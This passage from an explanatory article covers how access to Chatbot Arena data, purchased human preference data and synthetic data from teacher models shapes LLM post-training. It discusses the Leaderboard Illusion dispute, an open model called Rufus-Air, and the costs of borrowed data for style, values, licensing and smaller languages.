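Access to data also depends on who hosts the model. A company that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer must use public data or request 20% of the data from its model's comparisons, including the votes. Much of the advantage therefore comes from seeing users' prompts rather than their preferences.

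Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help by training a 7B base model from Cohere, where several of them worked. They ran SFT three times with the same number of steps, changing only the share of examples from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
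|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that Arena data helps a model overfit to Arena. But MMLU is a poor test of chat, so the model may also have become better at answering the kinds of questions people ask on the site.

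The experiment is also about instruction data, because the model was trained on examples with the SFT loss and never on votes. It shows the value of prompts, and perhaps answers, that resemble the test, but not the value of human preferences. Someone with the same prompts and a good teacher model might get much of the benefit without any votes.

LMArena, the company behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 112% gain had nothing to do with human voters, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a model. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its model rankings correlate very closely with the site's, but LMArena is right that this doesn't establish how much a model trained for the test would gain with real voters.

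LMArena also objected to the figure for open models, giving 40.9% instead of 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open models, which have the least access to other kinds of private data. The open-weight and fully open shares in the table add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors, and that any developer may test unreleased models if there is capacity. Even if both policies are reasonable, they can give the most data to developers that already have the strongest models and the most versions to test. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 has the same estimates for the two largest shares as the earlier version.

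### Open-weight companies and fully open projects

Averages for "open models" hide a large difference in access to preference data.

| Developer | What it publishes | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, for Llama 2 and 3 | Model weights | Bought large private collections |
| Nvidia, for Nemotron | Model weights and some training data | Buys comparisons and publishes some |
| Ai2, for Tülu 3 | Weights, post-training data and code | Bought none |
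| Amazon, for Rufus-Air | A detailed recipe based on public data | Bought none, but used a public reward model |

The shortage mainly affects projects such as Ai2's, which want others to be able to inspect and reuse everything. A company that releases only model weights can sign a contract that forbids publishing the data, but a fully open project can't use that data without giving up part of its purpose.

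Companies with popular products can also collect preference data from their users. Lambert describes how OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer. Companies can collect these judgements on their newest model's answers, which keeps the data on-policy. Ai2 has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its public demonstrations, but research demonstrations probably attract far less feedback.

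Fully open projects have still done well without this data. Ai2 reported that Tülu 3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on average, starting from the same base models. In some ways this is better evidence than Rufus-Air, because Meta is known to have trained its assistant on large numbers of human comparisons. But Ai2 chose the tests, and it benefited from newer data and strong models from other companies.

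### What it costs to rely on other models

Rufus-Air's 17 SFT datasets are much less independent than data from 17 separate groups of writers would be. Models from Alibaba helped produce at least eight of them. Another Alibaba model wrote instruction-following prompts, a third judged answers during the web-research stage, and Skywork built the reward model for RLHF on a fourth. Benchmark scores can hide this drawback of borrowed data, which is easier to see in the list of models used to write and judge it.

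Shared style is probably the best-documented drawback of training on other models' outputs. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's conversations copied its lists and confident tone, and Geng and Lambert saw models call themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Karouzos and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 suggests that learning from only a few teachers can also make a model's answers less varied. A judge model from the same family as a teacher may favor that teacher's style, so adding more synthetic preference data won't necessarily correct the problem.

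A developer can search the training data for a model's name and delete it, but values are harder to find. Suppose a teacher model readily discusses one political party's failures but is vague about another's. Each answer may look acceptable alone, and a filter for false or offensive statements would keep them all. The student model then learns the pattern from thousands of examples. Experiments on survey opinions by Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that training can amplify such an imbalance. Nobody has measured how much of this happened in Rufus-Air, whose benchmarks include no test of political or moral views.

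Human preferences have the same problem in principle, since annotators have values and employers give them instructions. But a project that collects its own judgements can choose the annotators, publish their instructions and compare groups that disagree. If it borrows answers instead, it takes on choices that another company may never have explained.

The data can also carry legal restrictions. The dataset page for AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, one of the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air, permits only research use, even though the model that generated the data has a permissive licence. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the recipe would have to replace that dataset or get permission.

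Synthetic data may serve smaller languages worst. A teacher model that makes frequent mistakes in Welsh will repeat them in a million synthetic answers, and a judge model with the same weakness may miss them. Developers working in English can replace a poor teacher, but there may be no good one for Welsh. Ai2 saw multilingual scores fall when it trained Tülu 2 on mostly English data. Rufus-Air's lead doesn't show that it does well in other languages, because none of its 20 benchmarks is designed to test them.

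Open projects have less access to real users, which makes this harder to fix. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone made up 15.7% in December 2024. The companies that receive most of those prompts can see what Russian speakers ask and where the companies' own models fail. An open project has to recruit speakers itself or wait for a public release. For a language with few users on the site, even a full release might contain too few examples to help.
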